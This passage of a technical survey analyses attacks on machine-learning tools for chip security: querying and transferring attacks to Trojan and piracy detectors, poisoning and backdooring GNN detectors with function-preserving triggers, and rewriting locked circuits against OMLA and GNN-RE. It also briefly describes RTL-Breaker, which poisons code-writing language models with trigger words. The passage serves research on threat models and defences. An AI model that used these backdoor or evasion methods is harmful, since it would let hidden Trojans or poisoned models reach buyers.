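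That ratio probably overstates NetDeTox's advantage, because AttackGNN trains one agent on all 31 GNN4IP circuits, and its 2,500 queries come to about 81 per circuit. NetDeTox's 9.16 appears to be an average per circuit. If so, NetDeTox needs about a ninth as many queries as AttackGNN with its best language model, and about a third as many with its worst.

| Attack | Approximate number of queries | Basis |
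|---|---|---|
| TrojanGYM | 4 or 5 per Trojan at most | Limit set by its developers |
| LLMPirate | 5 per netlist for each language model | One for each replacement strategy |
| NetDeTox on GNN4IP | 9 to 24 | Reported averages, by language model |
| NetDeTox on GNN-RE | 17 to 121 | Reported averages, by language model |
| Gate edits in R-HTDetector | 280 | Five rounds on a hypothetical Trojan of 30 gates, with two possible replacements for each |
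| AttackGNN | 9,600, or 2,400 per tool | Estimate from training speed |

Few real attackers could make even the smaller numbers of queries against a buyer's private detector. An outside vendor gets one query per delivery, and the answer is at best an acceptance or a rejection. If the detector catches the Trojan, the vendor may lose the customer and face an investigation, so it can't simply learn from the failure and try again. A pirate is in a similar position, because the owner of the original design runs the comparison after the copy has gone on sale.

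A rogue employee of the buyer could make 9,600 queries overnight, at about 4.5 seconds each. But an employee who can run the detector all night can probably also copy it, which would give the vendor full access. Outsiders can't make that many queries. An attacker is therefore unlikely to be able to make thousands of queries to a private, in-house detector without having any other access to it.

### Running the detector at home or renting it

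The attacker's position is much stronger if the buyer uses a public tool. Gohil and colleagues downloaded the code for their targets and ran it on their own machine, so they had access to the weights, although AttackGNN never used them. A vendor could do the same. The necessary skills are not rare either. *GUIDE* (2026), a set of teaching units on AI in chip design, includes a lab based on LLMPirate in which students rewrite circuits and run piracy detectors on each version. An attacker with a copy of the buyer's exact model can test circuits privately and deliver only the one that worked.

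A detector sold as a service, like the one that Karn and colleagues imitated, gives outsiders a legitimate way to query it. Hasegawa and colleagues note that attackers may also be able to use a real one, HTfinder, from Toshiba Information Systems. HTfinder opened in December 2020, was still on offer at the end of November 2025, and carries out a few inspections a year, according to *設計・製造におけるチップの脆弱性検知手法の研究開発*, a review by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications of a state-funded project on finding vulnerabilities in chips.

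At five inspections a year, 9,600 queries would take almost 2,000 years. Even NetDeTox's nine queries would take up the service's entire business for nearly two years, and the staff would surely notice. Demand could grow, since chip companies told the project's researchers that they would accept security checks if rules, such as those for government procurement, required them. An automated service with thousands of customers would be much easier to abuse.

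Querying a service also carries a risk that running the tool locally does not, because each submission gives the provider a copy of the infected block. AttackGNN and NetDeTox produce long series of circuits with the same function, so a provider could look for such a series by running an equivalence checker on successive submissions from one customer. Honest customers also resubmit their designs, but seldom dozens of times with only the gates changed. This check would not catch a vendor that changed the Trojan itself between submissions, as TrojanGYM does.

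### Substitute models

If the buyer has trained its own detector, the attacker can train a substitute for it. The attacker needs labeled circuits, which it can take from a public collection such as TrustHub or obtain by querying the real detector. It then searches for a circuit that fools the substitute and delivers that circuit, hoping the real detector will make the same mistake.

Knowing the method helps an attacker a great deal. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications describes a detector from the research that contributed to HTfinder. It is a neural network with 11 input features and hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 units, and it caught at least 84% of Trojan nets in benchmark circuits. Anyone could build a similar detector from this description and TrustHub's circuits, without querying the tool. The commercial HTfinder service may use a different network, and the attacker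 would have no easy way to tell.

The value of a substitute depends on the transfer rate. If $g$ is the substitute and $f$ the real detector, the transfer rate is

$$t = \Pr(c' \text{ fools } f \mid c' \text{ fools } g)$$

An attacker should compare the transfer rate $t$ with the share of all its altered circuits that fool the real detector $f$. If 40% of random rewrites get past $f$, a substitute with a transfer rate of 45% adds very little. The vendor also has only one delivery, so a transfer rate of 50% gives it an even chance of exposure. An attacker with the real model would know the outcome before delivery.

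### Whether attacks transfer

Researchers don't appear to have tested transfer directly on circuits by training a substitute, attacking it and trying the results on a separate detector. Wang and colleagues write of "transferability" across several tools, but they queried each tool directly. Karn and colleagues also attacked each model separately, so their flip rates show which models were fragile but not whether the same change would fool two of them.

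The R-HTDetector study gives some evidence on whether edits tuned against one detector also work against another. Its percentages suggest that both detectors faced edits tuned against the ordinary one. If so, the edits transferred only in part, since they lowered R-HTDetector's detection rate much less than the ordinary detector's. However, R-HTDetector had trained on similar edits, and an unprepared detector would probably have done worse.

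The GHOST designs give a second indication. Half of the Trojans that got past the original GNN4TJ also got past the four-model ensemble in *TrojanGYM*. *TrojanGYM* also mentions that the developers of SilentBite, another Trojan-insertion tool, detected far more of GHOST's Trojans with their own graph-based detector than GHOST's developers had. Nobody had tuned these Trojans against a particular model, so they test whether detectors miss the same Trojans and are only indirect evidence about transfer.

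Recall also differed between language models on the altered RTL that Badawy used. Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o both had 85.7% recall, while Gemini 1.5 Pro detected every Trojan. A recall of 85.7% is consistent with detecting six of seven Trojans, so the difference may be a single Trojan.

Even copies of the same tool can give different results. GNN4TJ missed every GHOST design but flagged every circuit in the AttackGNN tests. The circuits differed, and the training may have too, but an attacker who practised on one copy could have learned almost nothing about the other.

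The best result for substitute models comes from malware detection, where the attack by Pudukotai Dinakarrao and colleagues transferred from their substitute to another type of classifier. But their attacker had much finer control over the detector's inputs than a netlist allows.

A buyer can lower the transfer rate by training on private circuits and retraining often. The defender in *TrojanGYM*'s threat model retrains continually on new Trojans, so a stolen copy of the model becomes only a substitute as soon as the defender deploys the next version.

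### Kerckhoffs's principle

The usual reason for testing a detector against an attacker who knows everything about it comes from cryptography. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captured the whole system, as long as the key stayed secret. Methods leak through captured equipment, former employees and patient analysis, and a user can replace a key much more easily than a method.

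The argument also applies well to chip tools. Their developers publish the methods and often the code, staff move between companies, and a vendor can buy the same software as its customers. An attacker can ignore anything it knows, so extra knowledge never makes its best possible attack worse. If no attacker with full access can fool a detector using a given set of circuit changes, no attacker with less access can either.

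In practice, researchers test particular attacks rather than the best possible one. Full access also helps less with circuits than with images, because the attacker may be unable to build a circuit that matches the feature matrix found by following the gradient. A detector that withstands a gradient-based attack using its weights could still fail against AttackGNN, which uses only labels. A worst-case test should therefore include both searches over real circuits and attacks that exploit the weights.

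The comparison with ciphers is also imperfect because a detector has no key. Its weights are the closest equivalent, but replacing them means retraining the model, and the new version may misclassify many of the same inputs. Logic locking fits the principle better, since the designer assumes the foundry knows the locking scheme and keeps only the key secret.

Kerckhoffs's principle supports testing against a well-informed attacker, but it doesn't show that such an attacker is likely. Suppose an attack succeeds if and only if the attacker has full access to the model, and one hostile vendor in 50 can obtain it. Then 2% of hostile vendors would succeed, and a buyer might reduce its risk more by guarding the model than by retraining it.

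The principle also covers only what the attacker knows, so it doesn't justify assuming that a vendor can edit a feature file or send thousands of queries to a customer's private tool. A researcher who wants a worst case for a private detector should assume that the attacker has stolen the weights and can query its own copy without limit. For a tool that never leaves the buyer's building, this assumption can be easier to defend than black-box access, even though it gives the attacker more knowledge.

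## Attackers who control the training data or the training

An attacker who shapes a detector while it is learning, for example by planting a backdoor, doesn't have to steal its weights or query it thousands of times. Papers on chip tools often describe this as a single threat, but it can rest on any of three powers:

- Contributing data means adding circuits with true labels to a training set that somebody else uses.
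- Changing labels means marking infected circuits as clean, or clean ones as infected.
- Running the training means holding the dataset, choosing every setting and handing over the finished model.

The data a defender has depends on whether the attacker controls the training data or the training itself. *NNoculation* (2020) points out that victims of data poisoning train the model themselves and still have the training set, although they don't know which examples are bad. Users who outsource the training may have only a small set of clean examples for checking the model they get back.

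### Contributing honestly labelled examples

In *Poisoning the (Data) Well in ML-Based CAD*, Liu, Tan and colleagues study an attacker who can contribute training data but has no other control over the training. The target is a neural network that detects lithographic hotspots, which are places in a chip layout that are likely to print badly. The attacker is a layout designer who wants existing hotspots to reach the factory. The designer's colleagues train the network on the designer's layouts, which must follow the design rules and which a simulator labels correctly.

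The researchers added a small metal shape to 7,586 hotspot-free pieces of layout, equal to about 4.3% of the ordinary training examples. They copied the shape from the existing layouts and kept it at least 65 nanometres from its neighbours, so it didn't affect the circuit. Because they added it only to hotspot-free examples, the network learned to associate it with hotspot-free layouts. When they added it to layouts with hotspots, the network classified 97% of them as hotspot-free.

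A vendor could try the same thing against a Trojan detector by publishing clean designs that all contain the same harmless oddity. An auditor who checked every label would find nothing wrong. The vendor wouldn't need many designs, since four circuits make up about 15% of the training set in *PoisonedGNN*'s GNN4TJ experiments. But the attack in *PoisonedGNN* also changes labels, so it doesn't show whether an attack would work with correct labels.

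### Changing labels

In *A CatBoost Based Approach to Detect Label Flipping Poisoning Attack*, Sharma, Sharma and Pattanaik (2022) assume the attacker is on the team that prepares and labels the training data. The detector classifies each wire by six numbers that measure how hard it is to control and observe. The attacker finds a subset of the training examples from which a model learns well and flips the labels of a random fifth of them. After ten tries, the attacker keeps the set of flips that most reduces the model's performance on separate validation data.

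The table gives averages over 16 TrustHub circuits. The older attack comes from research on spam filters and flips only the labels of Trojan wires.

| Training data | Accuracy | Trojan wires caught | Clean wires flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 99.9% | 97.4% | 0.07% |
| Flipped by the new attack | 67.1% | 50.5% | 32.6% |
| Flipped by the older attack | 99.1% | 46.3% | 0.26% |
| New attack, then repaired by the defence | 99.7% | 89.5% | 0.17% |

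Sharma and colleagues consider their attack more effective because it does more damage overall. But a vendor with a Trojan to hide would prefer the older attack, which hides slightly more of the Trojan wires and leaves the detector's accuracy above 99%, so the buyer has little reason to be suspicious. Under the newer attack, the detector flags a third of all clean wires and would probably fail its first check.

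The defence uses CatBoost, a classifier built from many decision trees, to find the training examples that most increase the error on validation data. It then compares each of these examples with its nearest neighbours and changes its label if it differs from theirs. This restores accuracy almost completely, but the repaired detector still misses 10.5% of Trojan wires, compared with 2.5% before the attack. Accuracy barely reflects the difference because Trojan wires are rare.

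The defence also needs validation data that the attacker hasn't altered. For a public collection such as TrustHub, a simpler check is to compare the training labels with a fresh copy of the benchmarks.

### Handing over the training

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, set out the threat model in which the attacker runs the training. A user sends a trainer the training data and a description of a neural network $F$, including the number and size of its layers. The trainer returns the weights, $\Theta'$. The user doesn't fully trust the trainer, so the user tests the model on held-out examples and accepts it only if

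$$\mathcal{A}(F_{\Theta'}, D_{\text{valid}}) \ge a^*$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the accuracy and $a^*$ is the lowest accuracy the user will accept. The trainer may change the data, the labels and the learning settings, or even set the weights by hand. It can't change the network's architecture, because the user specified it.

*PoisonedGNN* applies this threat model to GNN4TJ and GNN4IP. The attack needs a trainer who plants the backdoor and a vendor or pirate who later uses it, though one party can fill both roles. The trainer adds the trigger to some infected circuits and relabels them as clean. The trainer also adds the trigger to some clean circuits without changing their labels.

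Backdoor attacks on other kinds of graph often use a random subgraph as the trigger, but random wiring breaks a circuit. *PoisonedGNN* confirmed this on c17, a tiny benchmark, and therefore uses a sub-circuit, which becomes a subgraph when the tool reads the design. The trigger must leave the circuit's function unchanged and pass coverage tests, which reveal signals that never switch and lines of code that never run during simulation.

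Adding a constant and then subtracting it preserves the function, but in the developers' 8-bit example only one bit in eight switched. They instead inverted bits repeatedly by XORing them with 1. In their 8-bit adder, the code XORs the sum with eight 1s twelve times before sending it to the output, which leaves the sum unchanged because twelve is even. All the bits in the added code switch during simulation because the developers start from a signal whose bits all switch.

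The trigger's size is measured as a fraction of the circuit's graph. For GNN4TJ, the developers poisoned between 15% and 25% of the training circuits and tested on the AES circuit, the RS232 serial port and the PIC microcontroller. The table gives averages over all three. The success rates for the two largest triggers are calculated from other averages in the paper.

| Trigger size | Extra nodes in the AES graph | Triggered circuits labelled clean | Accuracy without the trigger |
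|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 0 | – | 82.5% |
| 20% | 2,801 | 83% | 57% |
| 30% | 4,202 | 100% | 65% |
| 40% | 5,603 | 100% | 69% |
| 50% | 7,004 | 100% | 78% |

These are large additions, although the paper calls them minor perturbations. The smaller triggers also lower the detector's accuracy so much that a user who required 80% should reject it. The user might not notice, however, because the test sets contain only five, five and eight circuits. If the user requires four correct answers out of five, a model with a true accuracy of 57% has a 29% chance of passing, while a clean model with a true accuracy of 82.5% has a 21% chance of failing.

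The mix of test circuits makes the check weaker still. In a later experiment, a modified GNN4TJ labelled everything clean and scored 20% on the AES and PIC tests and 12.5% on the serial port test. Each test set must therefore contain exactly one clean circuit. A detector that labelled everything infected would score 80%, 80% and 87.5%, the same as the original GNN4TJ. A model could also get these scores without detecting Trojans at all, by labelling a circuit clean if it contained the XOR chain and infected if it didn't, and this would give the attacker a 100% success rate.

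The GNN4IP experiment uses more data, 2,701 pairs of netlists, but these are again versions of only three small designs. The average success rate rises from 75% to 84% and 93% as the trigger grows from 2% to 5% and 20% of the circuit. However, these rates count every triggered pair that the tool labels "not pirated", including pairs of unrelated circuits, for which the label is correct. Unrelated pairs make up 67% of the dataset, so a backdoor that did nothing would score about 67%. The weakest setting scored 67.42%. If the attacked pairs had the same mix as the dataset, about 25%, 51% and 78% of pirated pairs escaped detection at the three trigger sizes.

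The attack on GNN4IP worked best with a 20% trigger and 20% of the training data poisoned. Every pirated pair escaped detection, and accuracy on untouched circuits stayed at 100%. A 2% trigger also reached a 100% success rate, but the trainer had to poison 60% of the data.

### Smoothing and retraining as defences

*PoisonedGNN* tested a version of randomised smoothing that samples pieces of the graph instead of adding noise to its numbers. The model classified 20 random pieces of each circuit, and the majority answer became the result. Most pieces are expected to leave out the trigger, but most also leave out the Trojan. Clean accuracy fell from 80% to 20% on two of the test sets and from 87.5% to 12.5% on the third, which the paper summarises as a drop of about 75%.

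The attack still succeeded every time, but this is little evidence that the backdoor worked, because the smoothed detector would have passed the same Trojans without a trigger. The experiment shows that this kind of sampling is unsuitable for a tool that classifies whole designs. A method that kept suspicious regions intact might do better.

After 50 rounds of retraining on clean circuits, the attack's success rate was still 100% for AES, PIC and the serial port. After 200 rounds, as many as in the original training, it had fallen to 0% for AES and PIC but remained at 100% for the serial port. These models had the largest trigger and the heaviest poisoning. The tests only covered continued training of a backdoored model. A user who suspected the trainer could instead start again from random weights.

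The developers didn't test the attack on detectors that label individual gates, such as TrojanSAINT, but they expect these detectors to resist it because the trigger may lie outside the small neighbourhood that the model examines around each gate.

### Adding a second network

A trainer can also attach a second network that detects the trigger, without changing the detector itself. *Design of AI Trojans for Evading Machine Learning-based Detection of Hardware Trojans* (Pan and Mishra, 2022) does this to a detector that uses eight features from the input side of a suspicious region, such as the number of nearby flip-flops. The second network uses three features from the output side. If it detects the attacker's signature in them, it reverses the detector's answer.

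Pan and Mishra made function-preserving changes of fewer than 25 gates to create the signature. They tested 50 TrustHub netlists, on which the normal detector was 98.5% accurate. With a small second network, the success rate reached 100% after about five changes but fluctuated by about ten percentage points as the number of changes grew. A 22-layer network needed about 20 changes and was more stable.

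The attack also got past STRIP, a defence that blends a suspicious input with clean ones and checks whether the model's answers are unusually consistent. Pan and Mishra also report far better results than Nozawa and colleagues achieved with gate edits. The comparison favours the backdoor because its attacker supplies the detector, whereas Nozawa's attacker has to fool a detector they have not tampered with.

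Alrahis and Sinanoglu (2023), in *Graph Neural Networks for Hardware Vulnerability Analysis*, later combined a second GNN with GNN4TJ and used the XOR chain as the trigger. If $y$ is 1 when the normal model finds a Trojan and $x$ is 1 when the second model finds the trigger, the combined output is

$$z = y \wedge \neg x$$

The detector reports a Trojan only when there is no trigger. With a 50% trigger, all the triggered circuits passed and accuracy on clean inputs didn't fall. With a 20% trigger, between 80% and 87.5% passed, and accuracy fell on two of the three test sets.

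Both attacks fit the original threat model poorly. Gu and colleagues considered using a separate network to recognise the trigger, but ruled it out because the user specifies the architecture. A user who ordered one small GNN and received two could notice the extra weights. Pan and Mishra say that they prune and merge the networks to hide the second inside the first, but the merged weights still wouldn't fit the architecture that the user specified. The attack makes more sense if the user receives a finished program and never sees the model.

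### GRAFT's multiplexers

*GRAFT* (Kazemi Abharian and Pudukotai Dinakarrao, 2026) argues that a long chain of XORs looks artificial. It instead builds triggers from graphlets, which are small connected patterns of a few nodes, such as a triangle or a four-node ring. It counts the graphlets of three to five nodes in the available circuits and prefers patterns that never occur, then those with few edges, then those more common in circuits with the label the attacker wants. It places the trigger at nodes with many connections, where it should have more influence on the GNN.

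In the circuit, the trigger consists of multiplexers whose two data inputs carry the same signal. If both carry $x$ and the select signal is $s$, the output is

$$(s \wedge x) \vee (\neg s \wedge x) = x$$

In the full adder, for example, the attacker could connect both data inputs of a multiplexer to the carry and use *a* as the select signal. The carry stays the same, but the graph gains a node and several edges.

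GRAFT's success rate on GNN4IP was close to 100% when triggers made up 10% to 20% of the circuit and 5% to 15% of the training data was poisoned. On GNN4TJ, it was 98% to 100%, even with 5% poisoning. The Trojan datasets are the same size as in *PoisonedGNN*, so 5% is about one training circuit. That would make GRAFT much more efficient than the XOR chain, for which 15% was the lowest rate tested.

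The written results leave out accuracy on circuits without the trigger, which the user would check. *PoisonedGNN* calls this measure "backdoor accuracy", but Kazemi Abharian and Pudukotai Dinakarrao use that term for accuracy on circuits with the trigger. They report 17% to 25% for piracy detection and describe this low accuracy as evidence that the attack works. That accuracy is hard to reconcile with the success rate. If the test pairs had the same mix as the dataset, a model that called every pair "not pirated" would be right 67% of the time.

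Kazemi Abharian and Pudukotai Dinakarrao don't make clear who the attacker is. Their threat model describes a user who sends out a design, an adversary who gains access to it and adds triggers, and a trainer who returns a model. On this reading, the trainer is honest and the attacker can only alter data. But they also describe their threat model as consistent with earlier work, and cite the *BadNets* research, in which the trainer is the attacker. They don't say whether the adversary can change labels.

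The choice of trigger position adds to the confusion. The adversary can't see the target model, so it trains a substitute on the target's predictions, deletes nodes one at a time and observes which deletions matter most. A malicious trainer wouldn't need a substitute, and an outsider who did couldn't train one on the poisoned model's predictions, because that model doesn't exist until after the attacker has placed the triggers. The method could work if the user had an earlier model that the attacker could query, but the threat model would then have to include that access.

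### What synthesis does to the triggers

Synthesis removes redundant logic, and both kinds of trigger are redundant by design. *PoisonedGNN* reports that commercial synthesis produced identical netlists for a design with and without the XOR chain. The paper presents this as an advantage because the trigger leaves no trace in the chip. It also acknowledges that the customer can defend against the attack by synthesising a purchased block before checking it, which removes the trigger but leaves the Trojan in place.

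Kazemi Abharian and Pudukotai Dinakarrao report no synthesis test, only a check that the modified training circuits still worked correctly on 100,000 inputs. Their trigger uses multiplexers with identical data inputs, which a synthesis tool would normally replace with wires, so it probably wouldn't reach a detector that reads freshly synthesised gate-level netlists. It could still affect a tool like GNN4TJ that reads RTL directly, or a netlist check if the attacker adds the multiplexers after synthesis and the customer doesn't run synthesis again. Even without synthesis, a short script could list every multiplexer with two identical data inputs.

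An attacker could look for a trigger that survives synthesis, and *PoisonedGNN* suggests conditional statements. But logic that synthesis can't remove takes up chip area, and a trigger half the size of the original circuit would be expensive.

### Who would outsource the training now

Gu and colleagues wrote about image classifiers that took weeks to train on many graphics processors. They accepted that it was sensible to assume attackers can only alter data when models are "relatively cheap to train and therefore unlikely to be outsourced". Most published Trojan detectors fit that description.

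| Detector | Training data | Reported training effort |
|---|---|---|
| RTL detector by Yasaei and colleagues | 132 designs | About 4 to 5 minutes |
| Their netlist detector | Synthesised versions of the designs | About 30 to 90 minutes |
| TrojanSAINT, by Lashen and colleagues | TrustHub netlists, from a set of 17 | About 15 to 30 minutes per model |
| RTL detector by Thorat and colleagues | 35 of 51 designs | One graphics card |

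*PoisonedGNN* describes full retraining as potentially expensive, but it should take minutes for an RTL detector of this kind. The design house in that threat model also supplies the training circuits, so it already has clean data. A company that can design a chip can almost certainly run the training itself, and it can rent a cloud server without letting the provider choose the data and labels. The assumption that training is outsourced is therefore weak for small GNN detectors.

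The case for this threat model is stronger when a company buys a finished detector, because the supplier has run the whole training and the buyer may never see the data. A malicious supplier would still have to sell hardware blocks that the buyer will check with the detector, or work with a partner who does.

Language models are also bringing back dependence on other people's models. *TrojanLoC* (2025) describes a detector that uses language models already fine-tuned on RTL to turn code into vectors, and then trains small classifiers on those vectors. The buyer can train the classifiers with little compute but is unlikely to build the language model. Gu and colleagues tested this kind of reuse by backdooring a classifier of US traffic signs and retraining it on Swedish signs. Its accuracy still fell by 25% on average when the trigger was present. Nobody has yet reported a similar test on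 a Trojan detector based on a language model.

Current experiments with language models study models that write RTL. Knechtel and colleagues describe RTL-Breaker, in which an attacker plants rare words such as "robust" in public training data so that the model later writes a Trojan or a needlessly slow adder when a request contains one of those words. In *RTLGuard* (2026), which proposes a way to repair poisoned models, 8,000 of the 10,000 fine-tuning examples contain Trojans. Someone who uploads code to a public repository could hardly supply 80% of a company's training data, so that experiment is closer to one in which the attacker controls the whole training.

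Contributing data is probably the most realistic of the three powers, and it may become easier to use as datasets grow. The retrained detector in *TrojanGYM* was trained on 4,420 designs, and *TrojanLoC* uses more than 17,000, too many to inspect by hand. *SafeTune* (2026) proposes screening training examples automatically, by scoring both the structure of the code and the wording of the request before an RTL-writing model learns from them. Its Trojan examples are all expansions of 70 originals in five host designs, so a filter that works on them may miss an unfamiliar Trojan. A filter that looks for Trojans would also miss a harmless pattern in a clean, correctly labelled circuit, which is all that the layout designer in the study by Liu and colleagues contributed.

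## When the learned tool belongs to the attacker

When a foundry runs OMLA on a locked design, or a pirate runs GNN-RE on a stolen netlist, the designer wants the tool to fail. The designer can protect the chip by rewriting the circuit to fool the model, the same technique a thief can use to evade GNN4IP.

AttackGNN and NetDeTox each apply one threat model to all their targets, but this case needs a separate one. The designer knows the key and controls the whole circuit until the layout goes to the foundry. The chip must still work at the intended speed with the key loaded, and the designer pays for any extra area on every chip it sells. The foundry recovers the netlist from the layout and finds the key inputs by tracing the wires from the chip's protected memory. It has no working chip to compare against, at least until unlocked chips go on sale.

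The foundry also owns the model, and the designer can't query it, so the designer has to work with a substitute trained using the published method. By the time the foundry trains its model, the designer can no longer change the circuit.

### How OMLA learns to predict a key

Suppose a designer locks the carry of the full adder with an XOR gate. If the key bit is 0, the OR gate g5 can feed the XOR directly. If the bit is 1, the XOR flips the signal, so the designer has to put an inverter before the XOR, and synthesis merges the inverter with the OR gate to make a NOR. A NOR gate before the key gate therefore suggests a 1 but doesn't prove it, because the original circuit may have had a NOR gate there.

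OMLA learns how reliable such clues are in the circuit under attack. The foundry makes 1,000 copies of the locked netlist, adds 64 new key gates to each copy, and runs synthesis again. Because it chose the new key bits, it has 64,000 pieces of circuit for which it knows the correct bit. It trains on nine tenths of them and uses the rest to select the best model.

OMLA also adds a sign to each gate's distance from the key gate, to show whether the gate comes before or after it. The GNN then updates each gate $v$ with the rule

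$$h_v^{(l)} = \text{MLP}^{(l)}\left(h_v^{(l-1)} + \sum_{u \in N(v)} h_u^{(l-1)}\right)$$

where MLP is a small neural network and $N(v)$ is the set of neighbouring gates. The sum keeps the number of neighbours of each type, which an average would lose. After the last round, the model adds up the gate vectors and classifies the piece.

Training on the target circuit makes a large difference. Darjani, Kavand and colleagues report in *Discerning Limitations of GNN-based Attacks on Logic Locking* that OMLA reached at most 66% when it trained on a general set of circuits.

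### How GNN-RE labels gates

An attacker who steals a netlist doesn't know which gates belong to which part, so they train GNN-RE on other designs. They synthesise these designs from RTL and record the operation each gate came from. The model learns to classify each gate as adder, subtractor, comparator, multiplier or control logic.

The version that Zhao and Shamsi tested describes each gate with 12 numbers, which give its connections to the circuit's inputs and outputs, the number of neighbouring gates of each of eight types, and its incoming and outgoing connections. The carry gate has two neighbouring ANDs in the original full adder (g5) and two neighbouring NANDs in the nine-NAND version (n9), so the rewrite changes the gate's description even though it still computes the carry.

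### Results against models trained in advance

Gohil and colleagues tested AttackGNN on locked versions of four small benchmark circuits, on which OMLA had correctly predicted up to 95% of key bits. They trained one OMLA model for each circuit, as the method requires, and searched for rewrites that fooled it. For GNN-RE, they used 24 arithmetic circuits from the model's training set. Wang and colleagues ran NetDeTox on the same circuits with six language models.

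| Tool | What counted as success | AttackGNN | NetDeTox |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMLA | Key accuracy near 50% | 50% to 55% on all 4 circuits | Near 50% in 23 of 24 combinations of circuit and language model |
| GNN-RE | Gate accuracy of 25% or less | Achieved on all 24 circuits | Achieved in 141 of 144 combinations, with a lowest accuracy of 4.9% |

As in its other tests, AttackGNN needed only one successful rewrite per circuit.

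### Why 50% is the right target for a key

AttackGNN's reward for fooling OMLA is

$$r = e^{-5\,|0.5 - \alpha|}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of key bits that OMLA predicts correctly. The reward is 1 at an accuracy of 50%, but only 0.14 at 90% and 0.08 at 0%. Since the foundry can flip OMLA's answers, 0% is as useful to it as 100%, and 30% is as useful as 70%.

The fewer keys the foundry has left to try, the more it has learned. The table is based on a 64-bit key and a foundry that knows how many bits of its guess are wrong, but not which ones.

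| Result for a 64-bit key | Accuracy | Keys left to try |
|---|---|---|
| All 64 bits wrong | 0% | 1 |
| 6 bits wrong | 91% | 75 million |
| 32 bits wrong | 50% | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ |
| 32 bits right, the other 32 left blank | 50% | 4.3 billion |

The last row matters because some attacks on locking can leave a key bit undecided. *ALMOST* (Chowdhury, Alrahis and colleagues, 2023) counts blanks as errors and treats a score of 50% as guessing. But an attack that gets half the bits right and leaves the rest blank would also score 50%, and the foundry would know which half of the key it had. For attacks that can leave bits blank, researchers should report correct, wrong and blank bits separately.

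A single result near 50% may also be luck. If OMLA's true accuracy on rewritten circuits were 60% and its errors were independent, it would still score between 50% and 55% on about 19% of circuits with a 64-bit key. A search that tries many rewrites and keeps the best would easily find some of these circuits. They would be good enough if the foundry used exactly the same model, but a newly trained model would make different errors, and its expected accuracy on them would return to 60%.

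Key accuracy also treats all bits as equally important. *LIPSTICK* (2024) notes that it is generally the measure of success reported for learning-based attacks. In the full adder, one wrong bit on the carry makes every result wrong. In some other locks, a wrong key corrupts the output for only one input pattern, so a thief could sell chips that have a wrong key but almost never fail.

For GNN-RE, the lowest possible accuracy isn't the designer's best outcome either. Random guessing among five classes would score 20%, so 4.9% means the model is wrong more often than chance would predict. If it labelled every adder gate "comparator" and every comparator gate "adder", its accuracy on those gates would be 0%, but the thief could still see where each block began and ended. A better measure would be the model's accuracy after the thief renames the classes in the most favourable way. Neither AttackGNN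 nor NetDeTox reports this measure.

### What the foundry can do with the finished circuit

In both threat models, the learned model is fixed in advance, and Wang and colleagues also rule out retraining by the party that rewrites the circuit. These limits are reasonable for a designer, who has no access to the foundry's computers, but they don't stop the foundry from retraining its own model.

Let $A(f, c')$ be the accuracy of model $f$ on the key of the rewritten circuit $c'$. AttackGNN and NetDeTox in effect look for

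$$\min_{c'} \left|A(f_0, c') - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

for a model $f_0$ that already exists. A designer who expects the foundry to respond has to solve

$$\min_{c'} \max_{f \in F(c')} \left|A(f, c') - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

where $F(c')$ contains every model that the foundry could train after it receives $c'$. This is much harder, because the designer has to predict the outcome of training for each candidate circuit, while the foundry has to train only on the one it receives.

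The fixed-model assumption is especially doubtful for OMLA. The foundry normally adds key gates to the netlist it has received and trains the model on the result. If the designer has rewritten that netlist with AttackGNN, the training data comes from the rewritten circuit too. Testing a model trained on the earlier netlist shows how OMLA performs when the foundry doesn't train on data from the netlist it received.

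Chowdhury and colleagues measured the effect of such a mismatch on c5315, a benchmark circuit with about 2,300 gates. They synthesised the locked circuit with two recipes (sequences of synthesis steps) and trained an OMLA model for each.

| Recipe used for the circuit | Accuracy of the model trained on recipe 1 | Accuracy of the model trained on recipe 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe 1 | 57.5% | 52.3% |
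| Recipe 2 | 53.8% | 58.9% |

Training with the wrong recipe lowered the foundry's accuracy by about five points, and retraining with the right one recovered the loss. The test used ordinary recipes, not ones chosen to fool OMLA, so retraining might recover less against AttackGNN's recipes. Still, a designer can't count on keeping the full reduction in the foundry's accuracy.

The foundry can also resynthesise the circuit before the attack. Darjani and colleagues conclude that designers can't rely on changes to gate types and similar features, because anyone with the netlist can change them again. This applies to AttackGNN, which rewrites circuits by restricting the types of gate that synthesis may use.

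As with TrojanSAINT, AttackGNN could rewrite each circuit in only ten ways, and Gohil and colleagues published all ten. A thief who uses GNN-RE could therefore counter the attack even more simply, by applying each rewrite to their own labelled designs and adding the results to the training set. Nobody appears to have tested this, but Zhao and Shamsi found that training on rewritten circuits improved accuracy in their simpler experiments.

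Zhao and Shamsi also describe a theoretical limit on what rewriting can hide. A rewriting method that provably hid everything that can be hidden would be an indistinguishability obfuscator, which turns any two equivalent circuits of the same size into circuits that no efficient algorithm can tell apart. Cryptographers have long looked for one with low overhead. Even that wouldn't hide what the circuit computes, since a thief with the netlist of an adder can simulate it and see that it adds numbers.

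### 1,080 versions of the same circuit

A foundry can attack many versions of a locked circuit without knowing in advance which one leaks the most. In *Resynthesis-based Attacks Against Logic Locking*, Almeida, Aksoy and colleagues (2023) resynthesised each locked circuit in 1,080 ways by varying the effort and timing limits in a commercial tool, which produced about 410 to 540 distinct versions. They then ran SCOPE, an older attack that sets one key bit to 0 and then to 1, resynthesises the circuit each time, and compares properties such as area and power. For each key bit, they took the majority answer across all versions.

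They tried this on five benchmark circuits with four kinds of lock. The table gives totals over all five circuits, which have 256 key bits for each kind of lock.

| Lock | Correct bits from the original netlist | Correct bits after resynthesis |
|---|---|---|
| SKG-Lock | 129 of 129 answered | 250 of 250 answered |
| Anti-SAT | None answered | 148 of 256 answered |
| CASLock | None answered | 145 of 256 answered |
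| SFLL | None answered | 140 of 254 answered |

On SKG-Lock, resynthesis raised the share of key bits recovered from half to almost all, with no errors. On the other three locks, the answers were only slightly better than random guesses. Resynthesis took between 13 hours and about four days per circuit, a short time for a foundry that may hold the layout for years. In one case, 147 resynthesized versions gave the same result as all 521.

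SCOPE is not a GNN, and these experiments didn't include AttackGNN's circuits. But the same vote would work with OMLA if the foundry retrained it for each version or trained one model on many versions.

### Locks designed to resist learning

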